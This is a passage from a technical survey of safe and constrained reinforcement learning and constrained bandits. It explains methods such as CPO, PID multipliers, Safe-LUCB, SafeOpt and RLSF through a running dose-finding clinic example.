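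Their convergence proof also assumes that the learning algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy for every penalty weight. In a small grid world, where the agent had to avoid an unsafe bridge with 99% probability, the gap vanished when they optimised the policy exactly for each weight and shrank more slowly when they took a single gradient step instead. The gap grew when they forced the policy to act the same way throughout large blocks of the grid, and with the largest blocks the agent could not learn the task.

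A duality gap of zero means that the primal and dual values are equal, but it does not identify a safe policy. At λ = 3.33, for example, giving everyone the high dose also reaches the dual value of 0.7. The gap can reopen if the limit must hold across a range of possible transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the gap disappears only when the range shrinks to a single value. The worst case can differ between policies, so the guaranteed reward and cost of a mixture of two policies need not be the weighted averages of their individual guarantees.

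### Smaller steps and faster multipliers

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the method that Achiam and colleagues introduced, tries to keep every policy within the limit during training, as well as the last one. It allows only small changes to the policy and predicts their effect on the cost before making them. In the simplified form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives, each update solves

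maximise gᵀΔθ  subject to  J_C(π) + bᵀΔθ ≤ d  and  ½ ΔθᵀHΔθ ≤ δ.

Δθ is the change in the network's weights, g and b are the gradients of reward and cost, and H converts a change in weights into a change in the policy's behaviour. The last condition defines a "trust region" around the old policy, within which data from that policy still predict a new policy's cost reasonably well. CPO computes a new multiplier at each update rather than waiting for past excesses to build up. If no step in the trust region appears to meet the limit, it takes the step that reduces the cost fastest. In the clinic, CPO would raise the probability of the high dose from zero in small steps and stop near one half.

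The guarantee is weaker than this description suggests. Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's choice of action raises the expected cost compared with the old policy. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the second term is 1,400 times ε. The bound also assumes an exact solution of the update, whereas the practical algorithm uses approximations and estimates from samples.

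In five simulated robot tasks, CPO nevertheless kept the cost close to the limit, while an ordinary multiplier method with the same trust region often corrected too much or too little. In one run, the multiplier method kept the cost roughly within the limit until around iteration 350, when the four-legged robot learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. For most of these tests, Achiam and colleagues added to the cost a learned estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state. This gave CPO a safety margin and a signal that came earlier than the violation.

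Stooke and colleagues kept the multiplier and made it respond faster. They borrowed PID control, a standard technique for keeping a machine at a set point, and replaced the usual update with

λ = max{ 0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂ }.

Δ is the current excess cost, I is the running total of past excesses (kept from falling below zero), and ∂ is the latest rise in cost, or zero if the cost fell. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary update. The K_P term responds to a violation immediately, and the K_D term can act before the cost reaches the limit.

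Raising K_I alone also removed the oscillations in their experiments, but the robots then earned less reward because the multiplier jumped between extremes. Adding the first term damped the oscillations and kept the reward high over a wide range of K_I. The third term removed the remaining overshoot. However, no multiplier can give an algorithm that always picks one dose a reaction rate of 5%, so the policy itself has to be able to settle on a mix of doses.

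However, *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID control and ordinary multipliers, even after considerable tuning. Its proposed method adds the remaining safety budget to the state, as in the conversion to limits at every step. On a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal, the safety costs during training were as follows.

| Method | Average cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
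|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| Ordinary multiplier | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| PID multiplier | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| Remaining budget in the state | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

The PID multiplier gave a lower average cost than the ordinary multiplier but a higher extreme cost. With CPO and both multipliers, one episode in ten had a cost at least three times the average, which a limit on expected cost does not prevent.

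### Results from 2025 and 2026

Several recent methods penalise the policy before it reaches the limit. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a barrier, a penalty that grows as the average cost approaches the limit. Its main part is −(1/τ) log(d − J_C), where τ sets how sharply the penalty rises near the limit. With τ = 100, the clinic's best policy would give the high dose with probability 0.45, for a reaction rate of 4.7% and a benefit of 0.69. The clinic would lose 0.01 of benefit, but the best policy would now be a single, safe mix. The barrier's slope at that point is 3.33, the same as the earlier Lagrange multiplier. Yang and colleagues also add a bonus for exploring near the boundary and prove a bound on the duality gap, part of which shrinks as 1/τ.

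The method in *SafeMPO* (Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler, 2026) moves a policy towards safety in increments. It first finds better action probabilities, ignoring what a network can represent, and then trains the network to imitate them. The first step provably moves towards the set of safe policies. Mattick and colleagues prove that methods of this kind converge to the safe set, and report performance that matches or exceeds that of highly tuned competitors. Convergence does not rule out violations early in training, although they found the method more stable in that phase.

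*KFCPO* (2025) tests a CPO-like method that approximates the matrix H with less computation. The test task, from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, requires a simple robot to move to a goal past hazards. KFCPO's average cost was 21.46, within the limit. CPO earned the most reward, but its cost of 28.05 exceeded the limit. KFCPO's reward was 50.2% higher than that of a multiplier method built on trust regions, and 125% higher than that of PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to the widely used PPO algorithm. These figures are averages over the last ten rounds of training, so they don't measure how much cost each method incurred while learning.

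Comparisons of the older methods give conflicting results. In the tests of *SteinGate* (2026), multiplier methods stayed above the cost limit throughout, and CPO was close to or above it. In *CRAX* (2026), a new benchmark, PPO-Lagrangian was the safest baseline and the only one to meet every cost limit on the two harder levels. The tasks differ, and the tuning may also differ, which matters because multiplier methods are sensitive to it. A published ranking therefore cannot assure a developer that a method will stay within the limit on a new task. Greater safety can also reduce reward. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that had few violations on four robot tasks, but on the racing-car task it earned less reward than two competing safe-learning methods that violated the limit more often.

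### Learning an unknown CMDP

Unlike a simulator, a clinic that learns on patients has to count violations, because they can harm people. It also starts without knowing the reaction rates or how patients' conditions change. Efroni and colleagues analyse OptCMDP, an algorithm that explores by using optimistic estimates of the rewards, costs and transition probabilities. Before each episode, it puts confidence intervals around its estimates of all three, solves the linear program for the most favourable CMDP within those intervals, and follows the resulting policy for that episode.

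Suppose the clinic already knows everything except the high dose's reaction rate. The earlier interval for 100 high doses starts at 2.6%, so the optimistic clinic gives everyone the high dose. The interval for 400 starts at 5.3%, so the clinic gives the high dose to 91% of patients, for a true overall reaction rate of 7.5%. After 800 reactions in 10,000 high doses, the interval is narrow enough that the share falls to 55% and the true overall rate to 5.3%, a smaller violation of the limit.

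This is also the idea behind the proof. With high probability, the true CMDP lies within the intervals, so the best allowed policy always remains available to the algorithm. Any shortfall in reward or excess in cost must come from the width of the intervals, which shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of visits. Over K episodes of H steps each, regret and violation are both at most of order

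H² √(S N K),

ignoring logarithms and a term that does not grow with K. S is the number of states, and N is the largest number of states that can follow any one action. Doubling the length of an episode quadruples the bound.

### Violations that cancel

The linear program in OptCMDP has on the order of S²AH variables, where A is the number of actions. Efroni and colleagues also analyse two algorithms that use multipliers and need less computation, and prove bounds for them that again grow as √K. But these bounds apply to the sum of signed differences between cost and limit, so an episode below the limit can cancel one above it. The OptCMDP bound counts only the positive excesses, as in the definition of violation above.

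With the clinic's alternating doses, the signed totals of regret and violation are both zero over each pair of rounds, yet half of the patients face an 8% risk of a reaction. A clinic that cares only about its total number of reactions might accept this. But *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) points out that a driver cannot make up for hitting a wall by driving very carefully on the next trip.

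They trace the problem to oscillation in the algorithms themselves, so a better proof about the same algorithms would not remove it. To fix this, they add τ( H(π) + ½λ² ) to the Lagrangian, where H(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, and τ now sets the strength of the added terms. The entropy term rewards mixing, and the λ² term pulls the multiplier towards zero. With small enough steps, the latest policy and multiplier settle near a single solution.

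That solution is slightly off target. For the clinic with τ = 0.001, it gives the high dose with probability 0.56 and has a reaction rate of 5.3%. A smaller τ brings the rate closer to 5%, and the proof requires choosing τ based on the number of episodes. By adding optimistic exploration, Müller and colleagues obtain the first multiplier algorithm of this kind whose regret and violation both grow more slowly than the number of episodes when good episodes cannot offset bad ones. In their simulations in simple environments, the versions without the added terms did not achieve this slower growth. The result holds for problems with finitely many states and actions, and it allows violations in early episodes.

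## Exploring safely in constrained bandits

In some applications, early violations are unacceptable even if they stop later. The learner must then use a policy that meets the limit in every round, although it doesn't know the true costs. Because its evidence is random, it can guarantee this only with high probability. The usual method is to start with actions known to be safe and add others as the evidence allows.

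### Expanding the set of safe actions

Suppose a drug's reaction rate is θ times the dose and the limit is 5%. A clinic knows only that θ is at most 0.01, so it can safely give doses up to 5. The true θ is 0.005, so doses up to 10 would meet the limit. The clinic starts at a dose of 5, and 2.5% of patients have a reaction. After about 3,900 patients, the estimate of θ plus two standard errors falls to 0.006, and the clinic can raise the dose to 0.05/0.006, or about 8.3. Learning then speeds up, because one patient on a dose of 8.3 provides as much information about θ as 1.7 patients on a dose of 5.

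The clinic concluded that a dose of 8.3 was safe without having given anyone more than 5. It could do so only by assuming that the reaction rate is proportional to the dose. If the rate rises more steeply at high doses, 8.3 may be unsafe, and the data from lower doses may not show this.

In *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019) developed this idea into an algorithm called Safe-LUCB. An action is now a vector x, such as the doses of several drugs. Its average loss (a reward with the sign reversed) is µᵀx, and the action must satisfy µᵀBx ≤ c in every round. The learner knows the matrix B and the limit c but not the vector µ. It sees only a noisy loss after each action, but these losses are enough to estimate µᵀBx as well, because both depend on µ.

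1. The learner knows that the length of µ is at most S, so every action with ‖Bx‖ ≤ c/S is safe. For the first T′ rounds it picks actions at random from this set. In the dose example, c/S is 0.05/0.01 = 5.
2. In each later round, it estimates µ by least squares and draws a confidence region around the estimate. With high probability, the region contains the true µ in every round.
3. It keeps only the actions that would meet the limit for every value of µ in the region.
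4. Among those, it takes the action with the lowest loss under the most favourable µ in the region.

Safe-LUCB therefore uses pessimistic estimates of costs and optimistic estimates of rewards. OptCMDP, described above, uses optimistic estimates of both, so it can violate the limit.

### Regret and slack

An ordinary optimistic learner can always choose the best action, even before it knows which one that is, but a safe learner may have to exclude that action until it has proved the action safe. Amani and colleagues call the resulting loss the "regret of safety". It depends on the slack at the optimum, which is how far the best safe action's constraint value is below the limit.

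If the slack is positive and its size is known, the learner can explore for a number of rounds proportional to log T divided by the slack squared. With high probability, the best action is then in the safe set for all later rounds, and total regret is of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the example, suppose that the largest licensed dose is 7 and that benefit increases with dose. The best safe dose is then 7, which has a reaction rate of 3.5% and a slack of 1.5 percentage points. Giving about 850 patients a dose of 5 is enough to show that 7 is safe.

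Without that cap, the best dose is 10 and the slack is zero. The clinic can never add 10 to its safe set, because the upper bound on θ is always a little above 0.005. Even after treating 10,000 patients at doses close to the limit, it could go no higher than about 9.2. For zero or unknown slack, Amani and colleagues prove a regret bound of order T^(2/3). Exploring for T′ rounds adds regret at most proportional to T′, and each later round adds about 1/√T′ because the safe set still falls short of the optimum. The total, T′ + T/√T′, is smallest when T′ is of order T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √T.

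Amani and colleagues left open whether a better bound was possible with zero slack. Gangrade and Saligrama (2025), in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, list several later algorithms that achieve one. If the learner knows a safe action, the regret of these algorithms is of order

(1 + gap/margin) · √T,

ignoring logarithms and the number of dimensions. The gap is the difference in reward between the best action and the known safe one, and the margin is how far below the limit the safe action's cost is. The slack at the optimum no longer matters. The standard dose in the two-dose clinic has a gap of 0.1 and a margin of 0.03, so the factor is 4.3. A safe action with the same gap but a margin of only 0.001 would give a factor of 101.

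### Why the learner needs a safe place to start

Suppose a clinic has two new drugs and knows that one never causes reactions and the other causes them in 12% of patients, but doesn't know which is which. If it gives the first patient drug A with probability p and drug B otherwise, the patient's risk is 12p% if A is the harmful drug and 12(1 − p)% if B is. One of these is always at least 6%, so no choice of p keeps the risk within a 5% limit in both cases. Requiring the limit to hold only with high probability does not help, because the clinic has no data before the first patient.

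Bollini and colleagues therefore say that satisfying the constraints in every round requires assuming that a strictly safe strategy exists and that the learner knows it. A limit on the unknown parameters can serve the same purpose, as the bound on θ did. Without an upper bound on θ, the clinic's only safe dose would be zero, and it would learn nothing from giving that dose.

A safe strategy with a larger margin below the limit allows more exploration. Suppose the two-dose clinic knows that the standard dose has a 2% reaction rate but knows nothing about the high dose. Even if every high dose caused a reaction, the clinic could give it with probability 3% and stay within the overall limit of 5%. It would reach 400 high doses after about 13,000 patients. If 32 of the 400 had a reaction, the upper bound on the high dose's rate would be 10.7%, and the clinic could raise the probability to 34%.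 With half the margin, the initial probability would be about half as large. As with the coin flip, the limit holds only before the dose is drawn.

This calculation works because a patient can count as at most one reaction. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider harm with no such limit. Their learner receives an input and either abstains, for a reward of zero, or runs an existing policy whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. It can rely on the policy working on familiar inputs and on the policy's reward changing at a limited rate as inputs become less familiar. They prove that an algorithm that always runs the policy in the first round can have infinite expected regret. But if every input is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can learn safely whether to run the policy, and regret grows in proportion to T. Their algorithm experiments only near familiar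 inputs. Its regret grows more slowly than T for any fixed distribution of inputs, although the bound increases exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

A safe start may also not be enough if experiments use up a resource. Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, gives the example of a device that can tolerate only a limited amount of heat. In each round the controller picks a command u between 0 and 1 and earns a reward of u. A healthy device loses no thermal headroom, while a worn one loses θu². A noisy sensor reading with mean θu helps distinguish the two. Larger commands give more information, but they also use more headroom on a worn device.

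Suppose θ is 1 for a worn device, the headroom is 4 units and the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 1. Over T = 1,000 rounds, a controller can earn 1,000 if the device is known to be healthy, but only about 63 if it must stay safe for a worn device. To earn more than 63 with a violation probability of at most 1/T², the controller needs about 14 units of evidence, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. It can collect at most 2 before using up the worn device's headroom. Over a million rounds, it would need about 28 but could still collect at most 2. Regret therefore grows in proportion to T for every controller that must be safe in both cases.

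The dose-finding clinic avoids this problem because its 5% limit applies to each patient separately, so it can repeat a safe experiment indefinitely. Saligrama proves that regret of order √(T log T) is possible in a braking problem where full braking is both the safest action and an informative one.

### Limits on rounds, totals and comparisons with a baseline

Several kinds of bandit algorithm have a claim to safety, but they limit different things.

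| Method | What it limits | What the learner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stage-wise linear constraints | Average cost of the chosen action in every round | A linear cost, and a safe action or a bound on the parameters |
| SafeOpt | Value of an unknown function at every point tried | Some safe points and a measure of how smooth the function is |
| Conservative bandits | Shortfall in reward relative to a baseline, usually in total | A baseline policy |
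| Bandits with knapsacks | Total use of a resource over the whole run | A budget and an action that uses none of it |

Knapsack constraints let risk vary the most between rounds. With a budget of 50 reactions for 1,000 patients, the two-dose clinic could give the first 500 the standard dose and the rest the high dose, and still expect to meet the budget, as with the alternating doses earlier. Gangrade and Saligrama describe this as "banking" safety in some rounds and using it in others. Knapsack constraints suit resources such as money or energy, where only the total matters.

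A conservative bandit must keep its total reward at or above a fraction 1 − α of a baseline's at all times. With an average baseline benefit of 0.6 and α = 0.1, a clinic that has treated 90 patients with the baseline could give the next ten a treatment with no benefit. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) applies the constraint at every step, which would require an expected benefit of at least 0.54 for each patient. Its algorithm starts with the baseline action plus a random change small enough to meet this requirement. Neither version constrains anything besides reward, so a treatment with a high benefit could satisfy both even if it caused many reactions.

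The baseline requirement also guarantees little about how well the learner will eventually do. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) points out that a policy can satisfy it while losing an amount proportional to αT relative to the best policy. A stricter requirement is that the total loss relative to a fixed baseline action stay below a constant. But when the learner sees only the chosen action's outcome, meeting that requirement implies regret proportional to T against some other action in the worst case.

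SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, does not require costs to be linear. It uses a Gaussian process, a probability model of functions in which similar actions tend to have similar values. It starts from a few safe points and adds neighbouring points whose pessimistic estimate passes the safety threshold. Sui and colleagues tested it on film recommendations and on spinal cord stimulation, where some electrode settings could harm the patient. They prove that it converges to the best point it can reach safely, but it will not find a better setting that is safe but lies beyond a band of unsafe ones.

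The guarantee depends on an upper bound on the function's norm, a number that measures how strongly the function can vary. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) identifies this assumption as a central obstacle to using such algorithms in practice, because nobody knows the bound for a real system. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports significant safety violations in numerical experiments with invalid bounds. Many implementations also replace the theoretical confidence intervals with rules of thumb, which removes the guarantee.

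A simpler alternative, LoSBO, requires a limit on how fast the function can change and a limit on the noise. Suppose a dose of 5 has a reaction rate of at most 3% and the rate rises by at most half a percentage point per unit of dose. Doses up to 9 are then safe, with rates of at most 5%. If the rate actually rises by a full point per unit, a dose of 9 could have a rate of 7%. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that these limits are also unknown and about as hard to estimate as the norm. It proposes estimating an upper bound on the norm from the data and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm. Such estimates still need assumptions, because no finite set of measurements can rule out a narrow spike between the measured points.

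In most stage-wise methods, the limit applies to an action's average cost, so an unlucky outcome can still exceed it. *Safety by Design* (2026) instead keeps the realised cost under the limit with high probability. In its model, larger actions increase both the average cost and how much the cost varies, while an action of zero is always safe. Choosing a smaller action can therefore keep nearly all outcomes under the limit. This approach would not work for a reaction recorded as 0 or 1.

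### Cheaper algorithms and longer decisions

Choosing an action that is safe for every parameter in a confidence region can require a lot of computation. Gangrade and Saligrama reduce this computation with Thompson sampling, which adds random noise to the current estimates and acts as if the result were true. Their algorithm, S-COLTS, finds the best action under the noisy estimates, then moves it towards a known safe action until the upper bound on its cost is within the limit. If the noisy estimates suggested a dose of 9 but the clinic had established safety only up to 8.3, the algorithm would reduce the dose to 8.3. S-COLTS has no violations with high probability, and its regret is of order √T. Each round needs only linear constraints beyond those that define the available actions, whereas earlier efficient methods needed quadratic constraints, which are slower to solve.

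Two variants do not require a known safe action. They allow violations, but total violation grows only as √T, and safe rounds cannot cancel unsafe ones. Gangrade and Saligrama also cite a lower bound showing that regret or violation must grow at least as fast as √T without a known safe action.

Extending these methods from single choices to sequences is harder because the limit then applies to a whole policy. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) does this for linear CMDPs, where rewards and transitions depend linearly on a set of known features. With high probability, its algorithm keeps the expected total of the constrained quantity within the limit in every episode. The algorithm's regret is of order √K over K episodes, and the amount of computation does not depend on the number of states, which may be enormous.

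The algorithm starts with a known safe policy and runs it only while the uncertainty about that policy's cost is more than half its margin. In the two-dose clinic, it would give the standard dose to about 350 patients, until the reaction rate for that dose was known to within 1.5 percentage points. In general, the number of these episodes grows only with the logarithm of K. The algorithm then picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward estimate among those whose pessimistic cost estimate is within the limit.

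The best policy may still fail the pessimistic test, as the dose of 10 did, but some mixture of it and the safe policy passes. Kitamura and colleagues increase the bonus for uncertainty about the reward until the mixture's optimistic score is at least the best policy's true reward. The increase is larger when the margin is smaller. The policy the learner picks must score at least as high as the mixture, so any loss comes from uncertainty that shrinks with more data. This is how the method avoids the T^(2/3) bound.

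The larger bonus makes regret proportional to 1/margin. Kitamura and colleagues say it is unknown whether this factor can be removed from the √K term, but Bollini and colleagues describe the dependence as tight, citing another 2025 result. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) obtains the same dependence in problems where rewards can change arbitrarily between episodes. The algorithm it analyses mixes each proposed policy with a safe baseline, so when the margin is small, it seldom uses the proposed policy and learns slowly.

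Bollini and colleagues also require the algorithm to be replicable. If two clinics with the same true reaction rates run it with the same random seed, they should make the same sequence of choices with high probability, even though their patients' outcomes differ. The algorithm rounds its estimates to a randomly placed grid, so small differences in the data usually disappear. It also updates its strategy only occasionally. The version for strict constraints mixes each strategy with a known safe one, and its regret is still of order √T.

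### When costs can change arbitrarily

All the guarantees so far assume that the average cost of an action stays the same, so past patients are informative about future ones. An adversarial model instead lets rewards and costs follow any sequence, which can represent an opponent, a changing patient population or a new batch of a drug. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) proved in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* that no learner in this setting can guarantee that both regret and violation grow more slowly than T.

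*No-Regret is not enough! Bandits with General Constraints through Adaptive Regret Minimization* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli, 2024) gives a short proof using two possible futures. This version of the example has 1,000 rounds, and "excess" means cost minus the limit.

| Action | Rounds 1–500 | Rounds 501–1,000, future A | Rounds 501–1,000, future B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | Reward 1, excess 1 | Reward 0, excess −1 | Reward 1, excess 1 |
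| Cautious | Reward 0, excess −0.25 | Reward 0, excess −0.25 | Reward 0, excess almost 0 |

In future A, always taking the risky action earns 500 and has a total excess of zero, so it meets the limit on average. A learner that wants low regret must therefore take the risky action in nearly all of the first 500 rounds. But in future B it could not make up for the excess. To be safe there, it can take the risky action at most 100 times in the first half, because 100 × 1 is balanced by 400 × 0.25. It then earns only 100 in future A, for a regret of 400. Both quantities scale with the number of rounds, and the learner cannot tell the futures apart until it is too late. The proof lets safe rounds cancel unsafe ones, so a stricter definition of violation would not help.

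The difficulty comes from the constraints. If costs have fixed averages and only the rewards are adversarial, algorithms can achieve regret and violation of order √T. With adversarial constraints, a guarantee requires a weaker benchmark. One option is to compare the learner with a fraction of the best reward. Let ρ be the margin by which some strategy is safe in every round, and suppose no action ever has an excess above 1. A mixture that follows the best strategy with probability ρ/(1 + ρ) and the safe one otherwise has an excess of at most

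ρ/(1 + ρ) · 1 − 1/(1 + ρ) · ρ = 0

in every round. *A Unifying Framework for Online Optimization with Long-Term Constraints* (2022) shows that a learner can earn this fraction of the best reward, up to a term of order √T, while violation also grows as √T. In the example, ρ is 0.25 and the fraction is one fifth, or 100 out of 500. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction if violation has to grow more slowly than T.

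For CMDPs with episodes of H steps, *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (2024) proves a guarantee proportional to ρ/(ρ + H), because the excess can build up over the whole episode. With ρ = 0.25 and H = 10, ρ/(ρ + H) is only 2.4%.

Multiplier methods need more than low overall regret to reach even the fractional guarantee. Bernasconi and colleagues describe a sequence in which one action gives reward during the first third of the rounds, another gives reward during the second, and both violate the constraint during the last. A learner that switches actions at the right time collects twice as much reward over the first two thirds as any fixed action. That extra reward can offset the penalties for violating the constraint throughout the last third, so the learner's overall regret looks acceptable. They therefore require low regret over every interval of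 rounds, which prevents early gains from hiding later violations. Their method doesn't need to know ρ in advance. *Beyond Primal-Dual Methods in Bandits with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2024) reaches the same fraction without multipliers, by estimating the constraints optimistically and giving recent observations more weight when the constraints change.

Another option is to compare the learner only with strategies that meet the constraint in every round. *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025) uses this benchmark for problems with a continuous range of actions. The learner can discard any action that has broken a constraint, because the benchmark excludes it too. With this benchmark, *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret* (2026) shows that regret can stay at order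 √T while violation grows more slowly than √T. In the two-futures example, the best strategy allowed by this benchmark takes the risky action with probability 0.2 and earns 100 in future A, the same as the fractional benchmark. The learners in these problems see the whole reward and constraint functions after each round, much more than a clinic sees after giving one dose.

In *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026) keep the full benchmark, but their guarantee weakens as the costs become less stable. They measure instability by C, the total distance between the average costs in each round and the closest fixed set of costs. If a drug's reaction rate rises from 8% to 12% for 50 out of 10,000 patients, C is 50 × 0.04 = 2. When the learner sees only the chosen action's outcome, violation is of order √T + C and regret is of order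 √T + C√T, or about 102 and 300 here before constants and logarithms. If the rate rises for half of the patients, C is 200. The violation bound is then about 300, but the regret bound exceeds 20,000, which is more than the 10,000 that a learner could lose. Seeing the outcomes of all actions would reduce the regret bound to about 300, but the clinic has only bandit feedback.

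## Safety signals that are rare, late or expensive to label

The learners described so far receive a cost soon after each action or episode, but feedback about harm can be sparse for three reasons. Harm may be rare, so even complete records contain few examples of it. One label may cover a long sequence of actions without showing which of them caused the harm. Labeling may also require an expert's time, so most cases go unlabeled.

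### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a clinic has given a new dose to n patients and none has had a severe reaction. The two-standard-error interval used earlier is no help, because an observed rate of zero has an estimated standard error of zero. An exact bound is easy to derive, though. If the true rate is p and patients react independently, the chance of seeing no reactions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

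(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Solving for n gives the number of reaction-free patients needed to support a limit of p:

n ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − p).

For a 5% limit, the right-hand side is 58.4, so the clinic needs 59 patients. For 0.1% it is 2,994.2, so it needs 2,995.

| Limit on the rate of harm | Harm-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

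When p is small, log(1 − p) is close to −p, and log 0.05 is close to −3. The bound is therefore about 3/n, which drug-safety specialists call the rule of three. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) recommends the exact version for planning small trials and warns against inferring from a few cases without adverse events that a treatment is harmless.

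A rule that allows no reactions will also reject many safe treatments. The standard dose has a true reaction rate of 2%, well within the limit, but the chance that 59 patients in a row have no reaction is only 30%. To allow one reaction at the same 95% confidence, a clinic needs 93 patients.

The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and all test the same policy. Three thousand simulated drives down one street provide little evidence about other streets. A learner that updates its policy after every batch has only a few trials of each version, and applying evidence from an old version to a new one requires further assumptions. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that subgroups need their own counts too. If 300 of 3,000 reaction-free patients are elderly, the upper bound is 0.1% for patients overall but 1% for the elderly.

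Rare harm is easy to miss in an average. A catastrophe that has a cost of 100 and happens once in 1,000 episodes adds only 0.1 to the expected cost per episode, and 37% of batches of 1,000 episodes contain no catastrophe. *SteinGate* compares the whole distribution of recent costs with a safe reference distribution, and switches from improving reward to recovery when the tail looks different. This can detect a worsening tail, but not a kind of event that is absent from every recorded episode.

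### Caution reduces the evidence

The more a learner avoids harm, the less data it collects about it. The cautious clinic described earlier gives the high dose to 3% of patients, so it must treat almost 2,000 people to observe 59 high doses. If it stops giving the high dose, its estimate for that dose no longer changes.

Overestimates of a dose's risk can last longer than underestimates, because a clinic that abandons the dose collects no more data on it. Suppose an intermediate dose has a true reaction rate of 4%, which the limit allows. There is a 6% chance that at least two of the first ten patients react. If the clinic then abandons the dose, it will go on believing that the rate is 20% or more. If it had underestimated the rate instead, it would have kept using the dose, and later reactions would have corrected the mistake.

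*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) reports experiments with simulated robots in which a learner had to infer costs from feedback on its own behaviour. The learner became too cautious when it kept only about the last two rounds of feedback. The paper suggests that, without the older labels, it overestimated the cost of safe areas and then avoided the places where new feedback could have corrected the estimate. Keeping old labels is therefore a partial remedy that requires no new labelling. It does not help where the decision itself hides the outcome, as when a bank refuses a loan and never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

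### Spreading one label over many steps

A patient might receive a dose every morning for a week, after which a doctor records only whether the treatment went wrong. Working out how much each dose contributed is a credit assignment problem. The constrained algorithms described earlier need a cost for each step, so one approach is to estimate these costs from the weekly labels and then run an ordinary algorithm on the estimates.

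Chirra and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning from safety feedback (RLSF). They assume that every state-action pair is either safe or unsafe, and that the developer knows the limit on total cost. An evaluator watches a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions in one episode, and marks each segment unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step. A segment can be as long as the whole trajectory.

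The natural model multiplies the steps' probabilities of being safe to get the probability that the segment is safe. For long segments this product collapses towards zero. Even if every step has a 99% probability of being safe, the product over 1,000 steps is 0.00004, and training becomes unstable. RLSF instead copies the segment's label to every step in it and trains an ordinary classifier on the steps. Many of these labels are wrong, because an unsafe segment may consist almost entirely of safe steps. With enough data, the classifier's estimate for a state s and action a approaches

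p(safe) = g(s, a) / ( g(s, a) + b(s, a) ),

where g and b are how often the pair occurs in safe and unsafe segments. RLSF gives a pair a cost of 1 if this estimate is below one half.

Truly unsafe steps never occur in safe segments, so their estimate is zero and the classifier labels them correctly. It makes mistakes only on safe steps that often occur in unsafe segments. If mild nausea occurs 20 times in weeks that went wrong and 10 times in weeks that went well, its estimate is 1/3, and RLSF treats it as unsafe even if it is harmless. The inferred cost is therefore never below the true cost, so a policy that meets the limit on inferred cost also meets the limit on true cost. This guarantee requires correct labels and some feedback on every state and action.

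The following results show the percentage of steps that violated the constraint in tasks where each label covered a whole episode of 500 or 1,000 steps. SIM imitates trajectories that were both safe and high in reward, while SDM adds a bonus to the ordinary reward for resembling safe trajectories. Both baselines received a label for every trajectory. The known-cost column gives the best run of PPO-Lagrangian, and the other columns give averages over six runs.

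| Task | RLSF | SIM | SDM | Known costs | Trajectories labelled for RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 1.9 | 35.2 | 11.4 | 0.4 | 890 |
| Car Circle | 0.5 | 4.5 | 6.2 | 0.8 | 1,063 |
| Blocked Swimmer | 0.01 | 13.3 | 92.8 | 3.9 | 647 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.06 | 0.0 | 59.4 | 0.4 | 4,113 |
| Hopper | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1,925 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 4,170 |

SIM's perfect scores came at a price. On HalfCheetah, for example, it earned a reward of 257, compared with 2,113 for RLSF.

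Chirra and colleagues used a label for every step in the tasks where whole-episode labels did not work. In the tasks with small obstacles, contact was too brief for the classifier to detect. In the driving tasks, an untrained policy was so unsafe that every long segment would have had the same label. In Point Goal, where a robot drives to a target past obstacles, labeling every step meant 7,892 trajectories of up to 1,000 steps each, or up to nearly 8 million labels. A script with access to the true costs supplied these labels, which were too many for any human evaluator to provide.

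### When the limit is unknown as well

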